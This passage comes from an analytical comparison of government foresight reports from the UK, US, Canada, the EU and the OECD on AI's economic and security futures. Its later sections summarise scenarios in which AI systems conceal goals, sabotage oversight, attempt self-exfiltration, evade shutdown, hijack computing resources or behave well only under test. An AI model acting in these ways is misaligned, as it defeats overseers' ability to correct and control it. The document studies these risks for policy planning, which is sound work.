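| Slow Burn | Like electricity in the early 20th century; few firms succeed | Small uplift | Losses mostly among junior staff in certain sectors |
| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century; a sizeable minority of firms | Considerable uplift | Layoffs in exposed sectors; most people find other work, often for less |
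| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s; about half of firms | A boom, at early-2000s rates | Stable unemployment and rising wages |
| Transformation Economy | Faster than any precedent; the majority of firms | Reduced | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
| Take-Off | Faster than any precedent; most firms | As fast as in the post-war boom | Unemployment above recession levels |

Job displacement is higher in Take-Off than in Transformation Economy, yet growth is very fast. The office attributes this growth to heavy luxury spending by wealthy owners and an investment boom, including in British AI infrastructure. But Transformation Economy has wealthy owners too, and their spending does not prevent a slump. The office does not say how large the investment boom would have to be to make the difference, so the two scenarios do not give a finance ministry grounds to conclude that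 faster AI progress would turn a slump into a boom.

The office has not calculated these outcomes with an economic model. It says further modelling is under way and that a government unit on the future of work is analysing the effects of automation in more detail. It also describes the uplift in Open Frontier inconsistently, as "modest" in the summary but "considerable" in the annex, where it uses "modest" for Slow Burn.

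In Augmented Growth, the boom scenario, the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. That is just under 3% a year, which is moderate compared with some AI forecasts.

### Combinations the set leaves out

Five scenarios cannot cover everything, since six uncertainties with five levels each have 15,625 combinations. Two of the gaps matter for policy.

The first is very fast progress with good security. In the 2023 set, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The 2026 team merged it with Unpredictable Advanced AI to make Take-Off, and lowered the safety score to 1 to reflect the combined theme of misaligned systems.

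In the old "knife's edge" scenario (Scenario 4), the AI system had passed the agreed checks, but its evaluators could not tell whether it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The merger therefore removed a scenario in which AI appeared safe, and neither set of scenarios includes one in which extremely capable AI is clearly secure.

Even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, it could put millions out of work and give enormous power to whoever controls it. The Take-Off scenario combines these problems with misaligned systems and an arms race, so an official whose plan fails in that scenario may not know which problem caused the failure.

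The second gap is a future in which AI is capable but few organisations use it much. Every 2026 scenario with capability above 1 scores at least 4 for adoption, whereas Unpredictable Advanced AI combined a capability of 5 with a use of only 2. The office generally assumes that people will find more uses for better AI and trust it more, but it concedes that law, culture, restricted access or slow organisations could prevent this. A future with capable but little-used AI may be one of the most useful for a health or education department to test, since it has to deal with old computer systems and nervous users.

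### UK policy and likelihoods

In 2023 the office strictly applied its rule of leaving UK government policy out of the scenarios. Most experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, so it included no largely favourable scenario. The office also said it was "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030.

The 2026 team relaxed this approach by adding the Augmented Growth scenario, which fits the rule less well. In it, the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards with the EU and other allies. The UK could hardly have done so without a policy. AI has also transformed public services, which the government largely runs. If a department uses this scenario to test an AI safety plan, part of the plan's work will already have been done in the scenario.

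The rule also affects the chain of events in Transformation Economy. Governments usually respond to a slump by spending more or cutting taxes, and central banks cut interest rates, so a real slump might be milder than the one in the scenario.

The office gives no likelihoods either, but it states some expectations in its key findings. It expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which counts against Open Frontier. It also expects AI to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth, which does not fit easily with the small gains in Slow Burn. Readers can infer a rough ranking of the scenarios from these statements, although the office never says it has one.

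### Climate and ageing

The Government Office for Science calls its framing deliberately "techno-political". The scenarios concentrate on how the six uncertainties interact, and the Office encourages departments to work out the social effects in their own areas. This keeps the scenarios short enough to use but leaves out most other long-term trends.

Climate change featured more in the 2023 scenarios than in the 2026 ones. In 2023, one of the smaller uncertainties was whether cooperation on climate would help countries cooperate on AI, and every scenario had a passage on the environment. In the "knife's edge" scenario, for example, AI's demand for electricity made it harder to supply the rest of the economy with renewable energy, although AI might also bring fusion power sooner. The 2026 list of smaller uncertainties leaves out climate, and the 2026 scenarios have no environmental passages.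 They treat energy mostly as a limit on how much AI the country can run.

The scenarios can treat ageing as background up to 2030, but it could change the outlooks to 2040. In the Transformation Economy outlook, displaced workers gradually move into care, hospitality and construction for much lower wages. An older population will need more carers, so care jobs may be easier to find than the office suggests. But public money pays for much of that care, and tax revenue is falling in this scenario.

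## How do the United States and Canada fit AI into their long-range reports?

The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) explains in prose how large forces act on societies and states. It includes AI under technology, one of four basic forces, and AI helps bring about at least two of its five scenarios. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Canada's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, asked about 500 people to score 35 possible disruptions and choose which ones would make others more likely. The report lists AI as a separate disruption, ranked sixth.

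The American report, the last in its series, came out in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. Its claims about AI therefore show what intelligence analysts expected before most people had used a chatbot.

### AI in the layers of *Global Trends 2040*

The National Intelligence Council consulted a wide range of people, including high-school students in Washington, business leaders in Asia and civil-society groups in Africa. According to its *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*, contractors ran simulations and scenario exercises, and organisations such as RAND and Oxford Economics supplied research.

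The report's three layers are the structural forces (demography, environment, economics and technology), the responses of people and states to them, and the scenarios.

After talking to technology leaders, the Council identified three fields that could transform the world by 2040: AI, biotechnology, and new materials and manufacturing. The AI section takes up about two of the report's more than 140 pages, but AI also comes up under economics, society and international relations.

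A chart of AI's trajectory runs from 1970 to 2060. It lists antilock brakes, spam filters and facial recognition as narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task. AGI has no date on the chart, only a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

This order of layers suits demography better than AI, because demography is largely settled in advance. How good AI will be in 2040 depends on what governments and companies spend on it, and they spend more when they fear a rival. The Council recognises this when it describes the race for technological dominance as inseparable from the rivalry between the US and China. AI is therefore partly a result of the second layer as well as a cause of it, which a reader who follows the layers in order could easily miss.

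### Work, war and trust

#### Work

The National Intelligence Council cited studies estimating that automation could eliminate 9% of existing jobs within 15 to 20 years and radically change about a third. Judging from the past, it thought new technologies would probably create more jobs than they destroyed. It also cited a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would create 97 million jobs by 2025 and displace 85 million.

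The Council linked automation to ageing, a link missing from the trend report ESPAS published three years later. It expected companies in ageing countries to automate faster as their workers retired. If retirement ages stayed the same, the working-age population would shrink over two decades by 23% in South Korea, 19% in Japan, 17% in southern Europe, 13% in Germany and 11% in China.

All five figures are above 9%, so on these estimates ageing would remove workers faster than automation removed jobs. The comparison is rough, because a smaller population also buys less and the 9% comes from studies that predate AI able to write and program well. Still, it helps explain why the Council expected more trouble in countries with growing workforces, where more people would lose their jobs or face lower wages at the same level of automation.

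The Council was also hopeful about public finances. According to one study it cited, AI could add 1.2% a year to global GDP if 70% of companies used some form of it by 2030. Over ten years that comes to about 13%. Countries that gained could provide more services, reduce their debts and pay some of the costs of ageing. The UK Government Office for Science described the opposite outcome in Transformation Economy, where displaced workers spend less and much of the profit goes abroad. The American report assumes a country can keep and tax the gains, which is more plausible for the US than for most others.

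In a box headed "Could 2040 be jobless?", the Council mentioned economists who suspect machines may improve so quickly that job losses persist, but it did not build a scenario around that possibility.

#### War

The Council expected AI to give strong advantages to countries that built it into their armed forces. AI would improve existing weapons, defences and security systems, and militaries would develop techniques to confuse an enemy's AI. Wide use of AI in warfare would also make forces more likely to engage or escalate unintentionally.

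The Council also described how AI could lead to rivalry indirectly, through trade. If the first country to market an AI product can keep its lead, governments have a reason to restrict trade while they compete for position. These restrictions would further fragment world trade, which was already fragmenting for other reasons, such as disputes over farming and the wish to protect manufacturing jobs.

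#### Trust

The Council began its discussion of social cohesion with a decline in trust that had little to do with AI. The communications firm Edelman surveyed people's trust in business, media, government and non-governmental organisations. The gap between well-educated, well-off people and everyone else grew from 5 percentage points in 2012 to 16 in 2021. The Council associated declining trust with inequality, corruption and slow growth.

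It expected AI to make matters worse. Propagandists could use AI to tailor messages to large audiences, predict their reactions and adjust the messages almost immediately. People would find it harder to tell what was real, and many would fear surveillance by governments and companies. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the survey figures how much AI would widen the gap, because it had already tripled before generative AI was widely used.

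### AI's part in the five scenarios

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* is based on three questions, none of them about AI: how severe global challenges will be, how states and other groups will engage with the world, and what states will prioritise.

| Scenario | The world in 2040 | The part of AI or other technology |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The US and its allies lead a democratic revival | Joint research on AI, biotechnology and other fields produces an economic boom |
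| A World Adrift | Nobody enforces international rules, and China gains influence, especially in Asia | Technology fails to provide solutions |
| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China trade heavily but compete for leadership | The two powers compete for technological dominance, and China's camp relies on surveillance technology |
| Separate Silos | The world splits into self-sufficient blocs | AI, energy technology and 3D printing help make some blocs economically viable |
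| Tragedy and Mobilization | After a food catastrophe, the EU and China lead a coalition against climate change and poverty | Rich countries transfer advanced energy technology to poorer ones |

In the National Intelligence Council's scenario Renaissance of Democracies, technological breakthroughs raise productivity and growth, so governments can afford better services and people regain trust in government. New technology also helps to identify and debunk false information quickly. AI is therefore one of the causes of this world order, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence's five pathways do not mention AI.

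But AI always appears alongside other technologies, so an official cannot tell whether the boom would happen without it. The Council also included no scenario in which China leads the world in AI. In A World Adrift, China dominates Asia through growth, infrastructure and military pressure rather than AI. In Renaissance of Democracies, Chinese repression drives away scientists and stifles innovation. Repression has not had that effect on Chinese AI so far, since by 2026 China led in open-weight models.

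The speed of AI progress doesn't differ between the scenarios either, so a planner can use them to test how a policy would fare if the US and China traded freely or hardly at all, but not if AI advanced twice as fast as expected.

### Canada's 35 disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, focuses its report on disruptions, which it defines as potential events and circumstances that could affect how society functions and how people live, work and connect. Unlike trends, which are already visible, disruptions may never happen. The office describes each one in the present tense, as if it had already occurred.

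It compiled the list from published research, interviews with experts, conversations with policymakers and workshops. The 35 disruptions cover the economy (11), society (8), politics and geopolitics (8), the environment (5) and health (3). They range from civil war in the United States to an economic boom in the Canadian North.

About 500 officials, foresight experts and other contacts, inside and outside the federal government, then answered a survey. They rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated when it could happen, from one year away to ten or more. These are the ten disruptions with the highest combined scores for likelihood and impact. A dash means the disruption was outside the top ten on that measure.

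| Overall rank | Disruption | Years away | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | – |
| **6** | **Artificial intelligence runs wild** | **6** | **10** | **–** |
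| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | 8 | – | 10 |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 5 | 6 | – |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 6 | – | 3 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 6 | – | 9 |

AI ranks sixth overall, although it is only tenth for likelihood and lower still for impact. Several disruptions that rank above it on one measure rank below it on the other. World war, for example, ranks first for impact but is not among the ten most likely disruptions.

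#### What respondents were rating

The description under "Artificial intelligence runs wild" is milder than the title, which sounds like machines escaping control. In the description, AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society cannot keep up, and most people do not understand where and how others are using it. A respondent who reacted to the title may have rated a very different future from one who read the description.

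The office lists a broad range of possible consequences. Competition could tempt developers to cut corners, and regulators could fall behind. AI could repeat the biases in its training data, flood the public with fake content and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It could also use so much energy and water that it strains supplies and speeds up climate change.

AI has more weight in the survey than its sixth place suggests, because AI-generated content is also part of the top-ranked disruption, in which people cannot tell what is true. However, none of the 35 disruptions is about machines replacing workers, and the office discusses insecure work under downward social mobility without mentioning AI. This is surprising, since the effect on jobs is one of the main concerns about AI in the American, British and EU reports.

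#### How much the scores can bear

The 500 people who gave ratings far outnumbered the OECD's panel of experts, but they were the office's contacts and colleagues rather than a random sample of Canadians or of AI specialists. The office published their average ratings but not how much they disagreed.

Averaging distorts the estimates of timing most. Every disruption had an average date more than two but less than ten years away, but averages tend towards the middle. If half the respondents expected AI to run wild in two years and the other half in ten, the average would be six years, the same as the published figure.

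The likelihood scale also had no deadline. Someone who was certain that AI would run wild, but only in the 2040s, could reasonably have given it a 5.

Repeating the survey would show whether opinions are shifting. Policy Horizons Canada registered the series as annual, but the federal catalogue lists only the 2024 issue.

### Which disruptions could set off others

Policy Horizons Canada also wanted to know how the disruptions were connected. A full cross-impact table, as in the UK Ministry of Defence's method, would have needed 1,190 scores (35 × 34). Instead, the office selected seven disruptions and asked respondents to imagine that one of them had happened, then choose two related disruptions that would become more likely as a result.

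This takes at most 14 choices per person, and counting the choices shows which links many people consider important. But everyone had to choose two consequences for each disruption they were asked about, whether it seemed to have one serious consequence or ten. Nobody was asked what the other 28 disruptions might cause, so those could appear only as consequences.

The office drew a map of nine disruptions from the answers. Six are from the overall top ten:

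- Artificial intelligence runs wild.
- Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure.
- People cannot tell what is true.
- Democratic systems break down.
- Emergency response is overwhelmed.
- Billionaires run the world.

The remaining three scored lower but are strongly linked to these six: basic needs go unmet, clashes over values divide society, and Canadian national unity unravels. The office argues that these three deserve more attention than they would get on their scores alone.

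#### What a map adds to a list

Each department can find its own problem in a list of trends or risks and ignore the rest, but a map of how they connect gives officials a reason to plan together. For example, a wildfire might approach a town while a cyberattack has disabled the phone network and false AI-generated evacuation orders are circulating online. The fire service, the cybersecurity agency and the broadcaster might each have a good plan for its own part of the emergency and still fail, because each plan assumes that the other two systems work.

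A map can also help officials decide where to intervene. If one disruption leads to several others, preventing it may be cheaper than preparing for the others. But this works only if the links are causal, and the office is inconsistent about whether they are. It warns that the links do not imply cause and effect, but then predicts feedback loops and spillovers, which are causal claims.

#### Do links make each disruption more likely?

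The office also argues that the six prominent disruptions are even more probable because they are so closely connected, but close connections do not automatically make disruptions more probable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI runs wild. If it does, the chance that cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure is 70%, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. The overall chance of such cyberattacks is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

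| | No link between the two | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs wild | 40% | 40% |
| Cyberattacks disable infrastructure | 40% | 40% |
| Both happen | 16% | 28% |
| Neither happens | 36% | 48% |

The link makes it much more likely that both happen, which supports the office's warning about a "perfect storm". But it also makes it more likely that Canada avoids both, and it doesn't change how likely each one is on its own.

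The office could still be right if respondents ignored knock-on effects when they first rated each disruption. Some probably did, because they rated the disruptions separately. In that case, the original scores were too low, and the map helps correct them.

#### Links that reduce a risk

In the office's question about links, respondents could choose only disruptions that would become more likely. They could not answer, for example, that AI would make a disruption less likely, even though the office says that disruptions can bring opportunities as well as harm.

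The map places AI in a cluster of dangers but doesn't show that it might also help keep hospitals running. The office attributes the possible collapse of health care partly to an ageing population, a shortage of workers and limited funding. The National Intelligence Council thought AI could help with all three, by improving health care, making up for missing workers and raising the revenue to pay for an older population.

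## How far do the reports consider loss of control over AI?

The UK Government Office for Science examines loss of control over AI in much more depth than the other bodies. In one of its 2026 scenarios, the leading AI system hides its goals. In another, rogue systems evade shutdown even though AI progress has slowed, and in a third, people gradually stop overruling AI that works as intended. The broad trend reports from the EU, the UK Ministry of Defence, the United States and Canada mostly mention the danger briefly or warn about AI in general terms. Each team's subject and the uncertainties it chose to vary explain more of this difference than the reports' dates do.

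### Ten reports on one scale

A scale with five steps makes the reports easier to compare.

- Absent: the authors do not mention the danger.
- Named: they mention it without explaining it.
- Mechanism: they explain how people might lose control.
- Scenario: they build it into one of their futures.
- Consequences or responses: they work out what would follow, or what governments could do.

The table lists every step each team reached, because a team can skip steps, for instance by proposing a response to a danger it has not explained.

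| Report | Steps reached | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Named | Runaway AI, as an example of an existential risk |
| Government Office for Science, written in 2023 | All, with more on responses | Mostly active loss: systems that might evade oversight or improve themselves |
| Noonan and colleagues, 2024 | Named | One sentence on an "extreme risk" of AI taking over |
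| Policy Horizons Canada, 2024 | Named | "Artificial intelligence runs wild", which mostly means that society cannot keep up |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | Named in general terms, with a response | New risks from an unrestricted race, and cooperation on safety |
| OECD, 2024 | Named, with responses | Misaligned objectives, one of ten priority risks |
| European Commission, 2025 | Named by implication | A call to think about scenarios "including the extremes" |
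| ESPAS, 2025 | Named, with a response | Loss of control as an existential risk, and international cooperation |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | Scenario, but only for the conditions | AI that needs less and less supervision, and a variant with superintelligence |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | All, with more on consequences | Active and gradual loss, in separate scenarios |

The ratings for the Ministry of Defence and the European Commission are generous. Both gave warnings broad enough to include loss of control, but a reader new to the problem would not learn about it from them.

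The vocabulary can also mislead, because a report can mention autonomy, existential risk and superintelligence without explaining how anyone would lose control of AI. Autonomy means acting without step-by-step instructions, and an autonomous delivery van is under control as long as its owner can stop it. The Government Office for Science defined an existential risk in 2023 as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse, which a nuclear war could also cause. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds everyone at every mental task, would make control harder to keep, but people could lose control of weaker systems too.

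### Brief warnings in the broad reports

In the earliest of the ten reports, from 2021, the National Intelligence Council expected technological advances to increase the number of existential threats. Its examples included runaway AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but none of its five scenarios centered on runaway AI.

The 2024 ESPAS report has only one sentence on loss of control. It refers to AI "taking over", which suggests a sudden event with a clear winner, and it does not say which institution should act.

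Despite its title, the Canadian disruption is closer to gradual than to active loss of control. Policy Horizons Canada mentions AI exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure but does not make clear whether a human attacker would be directing it. This matters because police can arrest an attacker, whereas an AI acting on its own has to be found and switched off, possibly in several countries at once.

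The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* comes closest to discussing gradual loss of control where it identifies growing dependence on AI as a trend. A country that relies on AI to run its ports and hospitals cannot easily turn it off, even if every system has a working off switch.

The published text may understate what the ministry has considered. *GST 7* (2024), the full version of the seventh edition, has the lowest possible security classification so that many people can read it. The ministry planned follow-up papers on what the trends mean for defence and expected to keep some of them secret. If it had studied how its own AI or an enemy's might escape control, it would probably not have published the results.

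The European Commission's 2025 report is mostly about misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a bioweapon. Misuse is almost the opposite of loss of control, because the AI does exactly what the user wants. The two also need different remedies, since restricting who can use a powerful model helps against terrorists but does little if the model is misaligned and its authorised users trust it.

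### What the EU and OECD papers on AI add

The ESPAS paper of November 2025 goes further than the 2024 report by describing loss of control as an existential risk. It calls for international cooperation. Europe could propose an agreement, but its success would depend mainly on whether the US and China kept to it, since they have about 95% of the world's commercially available AI capacity by the paper's figures.

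The OECD's experts could agree that misaligned objectives were a priority and still disagree sharply about loss of control, because misalignment also has milder forms. For example, a trading system that breaks the law to meet its profit target is misaligned, but a manager could stop it.

In the OECD's 2026 scenarios, people supervise more capable AI less closely. This makes mistakes harder to notice in time, so people could lose control of the AI. But Hobbs and colleagues score only what AI can do, so a system that deceives its operators could get the same top scores as one that always obeys them.

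### The UK's first attempt, in 2023

The Government Office for Science made controllability one of the smaller uncertainties behind its first scenarios. The experts it consulted said that agency, autonomy, self-improvement, and the ability to evade human oversight and shutdown would make a serious or catastrophic outcome more likely.

The office saw two problems with relying on an off switch. A future system might resist being turned off, because it cannot achieve its goal once it has stopped running. Even if the switch works, people may not dare to use it. For example, a hospital cannot simply turn off the AI that schedules its operations if it no longer employs anyone who can do that work. The first problem is an example of active loss of control, and the second is an example of gradual loss.

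Two of the 2023 scenarios involve AI that acts, or might act, against its users' wishes. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, systems pirate software and hijack other people's data and computing power to complete their tasks. They have no secret plan, but they put finishing the task ahead of avoiding damage. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, some researchers fear that the leading system could get around its safeguards, train itself further and become superintelligent. The office does not say whether they are right.

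#### Responses and doubts

Drawing on both scenarios, the office wanted developers to design ways of recalling and containing an AI system long before anyone needs them, and to keep evaluating a model for long enough after its release. It also suggested that governments consider how to track, control or shut down open models. This is especially hard because nobody has a list of everyone who has copied an open model, and people who want one for crime will not give up their copies.

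The office also reported that many experts considered existential risk very unlikely, saw few plausible ways it could happen, and wanted more attention to existing harms. Some of those consulted thought the catastrophic outcomes of the "knife's edge" scenario were implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to plan for. In a companion paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (October 2023), the UK government concluded that it could not rule out an existential threat, though many experts thought one highly unlikely.

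#### Aligned with whom?

The 2023 team defined alignment as AI pursuing goals in line with society's values. One of its wildcards describes what could go wrong even if developers achieve this. An AI system learns how people treat their pets, notices that they treat farm animals very differently, and cannot decide what to do.

By 2026 the office was using a narrower definition, under which AI is aligned if it reliably does what its operators intend. This makes alignment easier to test, because an operator can say what she wanted, while no one can speak for all of society. But an AI that reliably helps a dictator monitor his opponents is aligned under the 2026 definition and misaligned under the 2023 one. So when the office describes systems in its newer scenarios as acting as intended, this only means that somebody controls them, and the public might still object to what they do.

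### Active and gradual loss in the 2026 scenarios

All five of the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios include some change in people's control over AI, even when the technology works well.

| Scenario | Do systems evade control? | Do people hand it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Rarely; they sometimes surprise users, for instance by deleting documents | To a small extent; workers check on their AI agents from time to time |
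| Open Frontier | Occasionally, with serious results | In some sectors, where firms give AI considerable autonomy |
| Augmented Growth | Mostly not | People stay involved, but many lose skills and struggle when AI fails |
| Transformation Economy | Mostly not | Yes; people override AI less and less |
| Take-Off | Yes; the leading system hides its goals | Yes; people approve advice they hardly understand |

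#### Take-Off: a system with concealed goals

Take-Off contains the most detailed account of active loss of control in any of the ten reports. It unfolds in five steps.

1. During training, the leading system picks up goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. Nobody intends this or notices it.
2. The US is in an arms race with China, so people dismiss safety concerns and let the system run critical infrastructure.
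3. The system hides its goals. Incidents look isolated, fixes appear to work, and its reasoning is too opaque to check.
4. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server.
5. Workers approve almost everything it recommends, which gives it more freedom to act.

In its outlook to 2040, the office says such systems could take extreme measures to keep or increase their power, such as disrupting national infrastructure or winning over powerful people. At worst, this could threaten humanity's existence.

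The office supports the first step by arguing that no known method makes AI reliably do what its operators intend. It cites an estimate that investment in AI's capabilities may be more than 100 times investment in alignment research. But it allows that existing methods may be good enough, or that AI may absorb human values from its training data. The first step is therefore possible but not inevitable, and the later steps depend on it.

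Take-Off is difficult to use because the reader knows that the system is misaligned, but hardly anyone inside the scenario does. An official might use it to test a rule that companies must report incidents and fix their causes. In Take-Off, companies report a few odd events, apply fixes and see the problems disappear, so the rule appears to work. To learn anything, the official has to ask what evidence would have exposed the deception, and whether anyone had both the access to find it and the authority to act on it. The only obvious clue is the leaked memo, and a government should not have to depend on leaks.

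#### Open Frontier: rogue systems despite slow progress

Open Frontier describes loss of control without very advanced AI. Progress has slowed, and skilled people are still better than AI at strategy and open-ended work. But operators occasionally lose control of AI systems because of misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one system to another. The rogue systems coordinate huge numbers of copies, gather resources, evade shutdown and increase their abilities over time. Some cause service outages.

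The office seems to contradict itself. It describes systems that struggle with open-ended tasks and still occasionally need people to step in, but evading shutdown for months sounds like a very open-ended task. One possible explanation is that AI in this scenario already outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, the skills a system would need most to survive on other people's computers. Having many copies may also help. If a thousand copies each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, about ten will probably get out.

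AI is as capable in Slow Burn as in Open Frontier but causes much less trouble. The main differences are that in Open Frontier AI is more widely available, attackers are generally ahead of defenders, and firms give AI more freedom. Open models have a safety benefit because outsiders can examine them more thoroughly, but they are harder to monitor and users can remove their safeguards. A government therefore can't assume that slower progress will solve the problem of control.

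#### Transformation Economy: handing over decisions

In Transformation Economy, AI systems mostly do what their operators want. People still give final approval to high-level strategic decisions, but they override AI less and less, which the office says gradually erodes human influence. In its outlook to 2040, the office adds that AI could come to do all AI research by itself. This could produce a sudden leap in ability that makes the systems harder to align, so gradual loss of control could lead to active loss of control.

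Staff may override an AI less often because it makes fewer mistakes or because they catch fewer of them. In a benefits office, for example, staff might overrule 10% of the AI's recommendations in its first year and 1% in its third. If the AI's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, staff may be checking as carefully as ever. But if it still makes mistakes in 10% of cases, at least nine out of ten mistakes now go through. A manager could find out which is true by planting errors and counting how many the staff catch. The scenario does not distinguish between these cases, though only the second is clearly a failure of oversight.

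In its evidence on control, the office also notes that monitoring can delay work and make a firm less competitive, so some firms may skip it. But a country that holds AI back to keep control over it faces a different danger. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists human displacement in decision-making as a risk of excessive adoption, and economic and military decline as a risk of slow or inadequate adoption. It lists loss of control to a rogue superintelligence separately.

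The British office is less consistent about where it puts gradual loss of control. Its evidence on security includes the possibility that people lose control by outsourcing their decisions, yet Transformation Economy scores 4 out of 5 for security. The sentence saying that people override AI less often is under labour displacement instead. An official who looked only at the security scores would conclude that there was little risk of losing control.

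#### "Potentially even existential harms"

In 2026, the office includes the danger in its main findings, writing that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In its 2023 findings, it warned of new risks but did not mention existential ones, which it raised in the introduction along with the experts' doubts. It does not repeat those doubts in the 2026 report.

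The finding is only that such harm is possible, and the condition about government intervention partly reflects the office's rule of leaving out UK policy. The office does not specify which government would have to intervene. In Take-Off the leading system is American, so a British law might protect British infrastructure without changing how the system's developers train it.

The office claims that AI could cause significant harm even without improving dramatically, including through systems outside human control and people's dependence on AI. This claim fits Open Frontier and Transformation Economy better than Take-Off, and it is also relevant to readers who do not expect superintelligence.

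The 2023 report lists policy implications after each scenario, including the advice on recall and containment. The 2026 report describes the harm more fully but leaves departments to work out most of the responses themselves.

### What explains the differences?

#### Date

Awareness of AI risk grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and, as might be expected, later reports in each series say more about it. ESPAS went from one sentence on the subject to calling loss of control an existential risk, and the British office moved existential harm into its main findings.

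But their dates cannot explain the difference between the British scenarios and the 2024 ESPAS report. The British team had finished its text by January 2024, three months before the ESPAS report appeared. Noonan and colleagues could not have read the scenarios, which the office did not publish until 2025, but the companion paper had been public since October 2023. Bareis and Ackerl, who criticise the catastrophic view of AI, note that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI. The Commission's president therefore knew of the idea well before EU officials finished their trend report.

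#### Time horizon

Reports that look further ahead tend to say less about loss of control over AI, although they have more reason to consider very advanced systems. The British scenarios look mainly to 2030 and discuss it most, while the Ministry of Defence looks to 2055 and builds no scenario around AI. The two ESPAS publications both look to 2040 but treat the danger very differently. A longer time horizon doesn't by itself lead authors to discuss loss of control.

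#### Remit

A report's subject is a better guide to how far it considers loss of control. All five broad reports only name the danger or give a general warning, while the five on AI alone generally go further. Part of the reason is that they have more space for the topic, but the Ministry of Defence's broad report went no further than a brief mention or general warning in 456 pages.

The British health department's adaptation of the 2026 scenarios is a small test of whether a department's remit affects how it treats loss of control. The Government Office for Science had asked under "security" whether AI would remain controllable and act as intended. The health department, which has a different remit, changed this to whether governance could manage risk without harming competitiveness.

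#### Authorship and consensus

People who study AI safety are more likely to write about it, but similar experts can evidently produce different reports when the question is different. The AI Security Institute worked on the 2026 British scenarios, and the OECD's expert group included members of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. Hamish Hobbs advised on the British scenarios and led the writing of the OECD's, yet the OECD's say much less about control.

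The need for agreement could also lead institutions to cut alarming passages. Nine institutions had to accept the 2024 ESPAS text, which may be why it says so little about loss of control. But OECD delegates reviewed the OECD's 2024 report before publication, and it still included misalignment. The National Intelligence Council and the Ministry of Defence did not need such broad consent, yet they also wrote little about loss of control. The need for consensus may affect how strongly a report describes the danger more than whether the report mentions it.

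#### Method

The UK Ministry of Defence starts from trends observable today, and ESPAS begins each chapter in a similar way. A large-scale loss of control over AI has never happened, so it cannot count as a trend. Scenarios could cover it, but the ministry and the National Intelligence Council vary the balance of power and the degree of cooperation between states in theirs, so nobody using either method has to decide whether AI stays under control.

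The Government Office for Science has to take a position on control over AI in every scenario, because security is one of the critical uncertainties it scores. The choice of uncertainties also helps to explain how the OECD's 2026 paper treats loss of control, since that paper varies AI's capability instead. Its remit explains this less well, because the paper is entirely about AI. The effects of method and remit are hard to separate, however, since a team with a broad remit will rarely use one of its few uncertainties for the behaviour of AI.

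#### Too few cases

Ten reports are too few to decide between six explanations. They come from only seven bodies and are not independent. The Commission belongs to ESPAS, the British and OECD projects shared two experts, and the second British set developed from the first. The two reports that discuss loss of control most also come from the same office. If a few officials there had been less interested in the subject, or if the UK had not hosted a summit on AI safety, most of the pattern might not exist.

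### Should the broad reports say more?

One reason for global trends reports to cover loss of control is who reads them. A general, an energy regulator or a finance minister is more likely to open a report on global trends than one about AI, and loss of control would affect all three. In Take-Off, it affects critical infrastructure and raises the risk of war. If only AI specialists read about such a future, the people who run the power grid may not plan for it.

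Broad reports also cover other disasters that may never happen. The Ministry of Defence includes a deadly pandemic and a regional war in its scenarios, and Canada's survey covered world war. The OECD quoted the speculative estimate of a tenfold increase in GDP. A report that includes such a gain can reasonably include the danger of losing control over AI, with the same warning that it is speculative.

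Broad reports can be defended for saying little about loss of control, because they have to cover every field and each additional page on AI leaves one fewer for water, disease or migration. Noonan and colleagues never promised a complete analysis of any trend. Officials may also stop trusting a foresight team that uses its limited space for events many experts consider very unlikely. Governments have other publications for the details, and specialists can update those more often.

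Bareis and Ackerl add the political objection that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy decisions and the distribution of power, and can make it hard for governments to change course. For example, a ministry may find it hard to close a large programme against rogue superintelligence, even if biased welfare software turns out to be the more urgent problem. Official foresight could strengthen this effect by making one account of the future look like the government's own view.

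These objections have some force against a long chapter on superintelligence, but much less against a page on gradual loss of control, which needs no speculative technology and suits the format of a trend report. Researchers can already observe relevant trends. The Government Office for Science cites work by the AI Security Institute, which examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the institute increasingly saw new interfaces in finance that let AI act with more autonomy, for instance by transferring assets or trading instead of only reading data.

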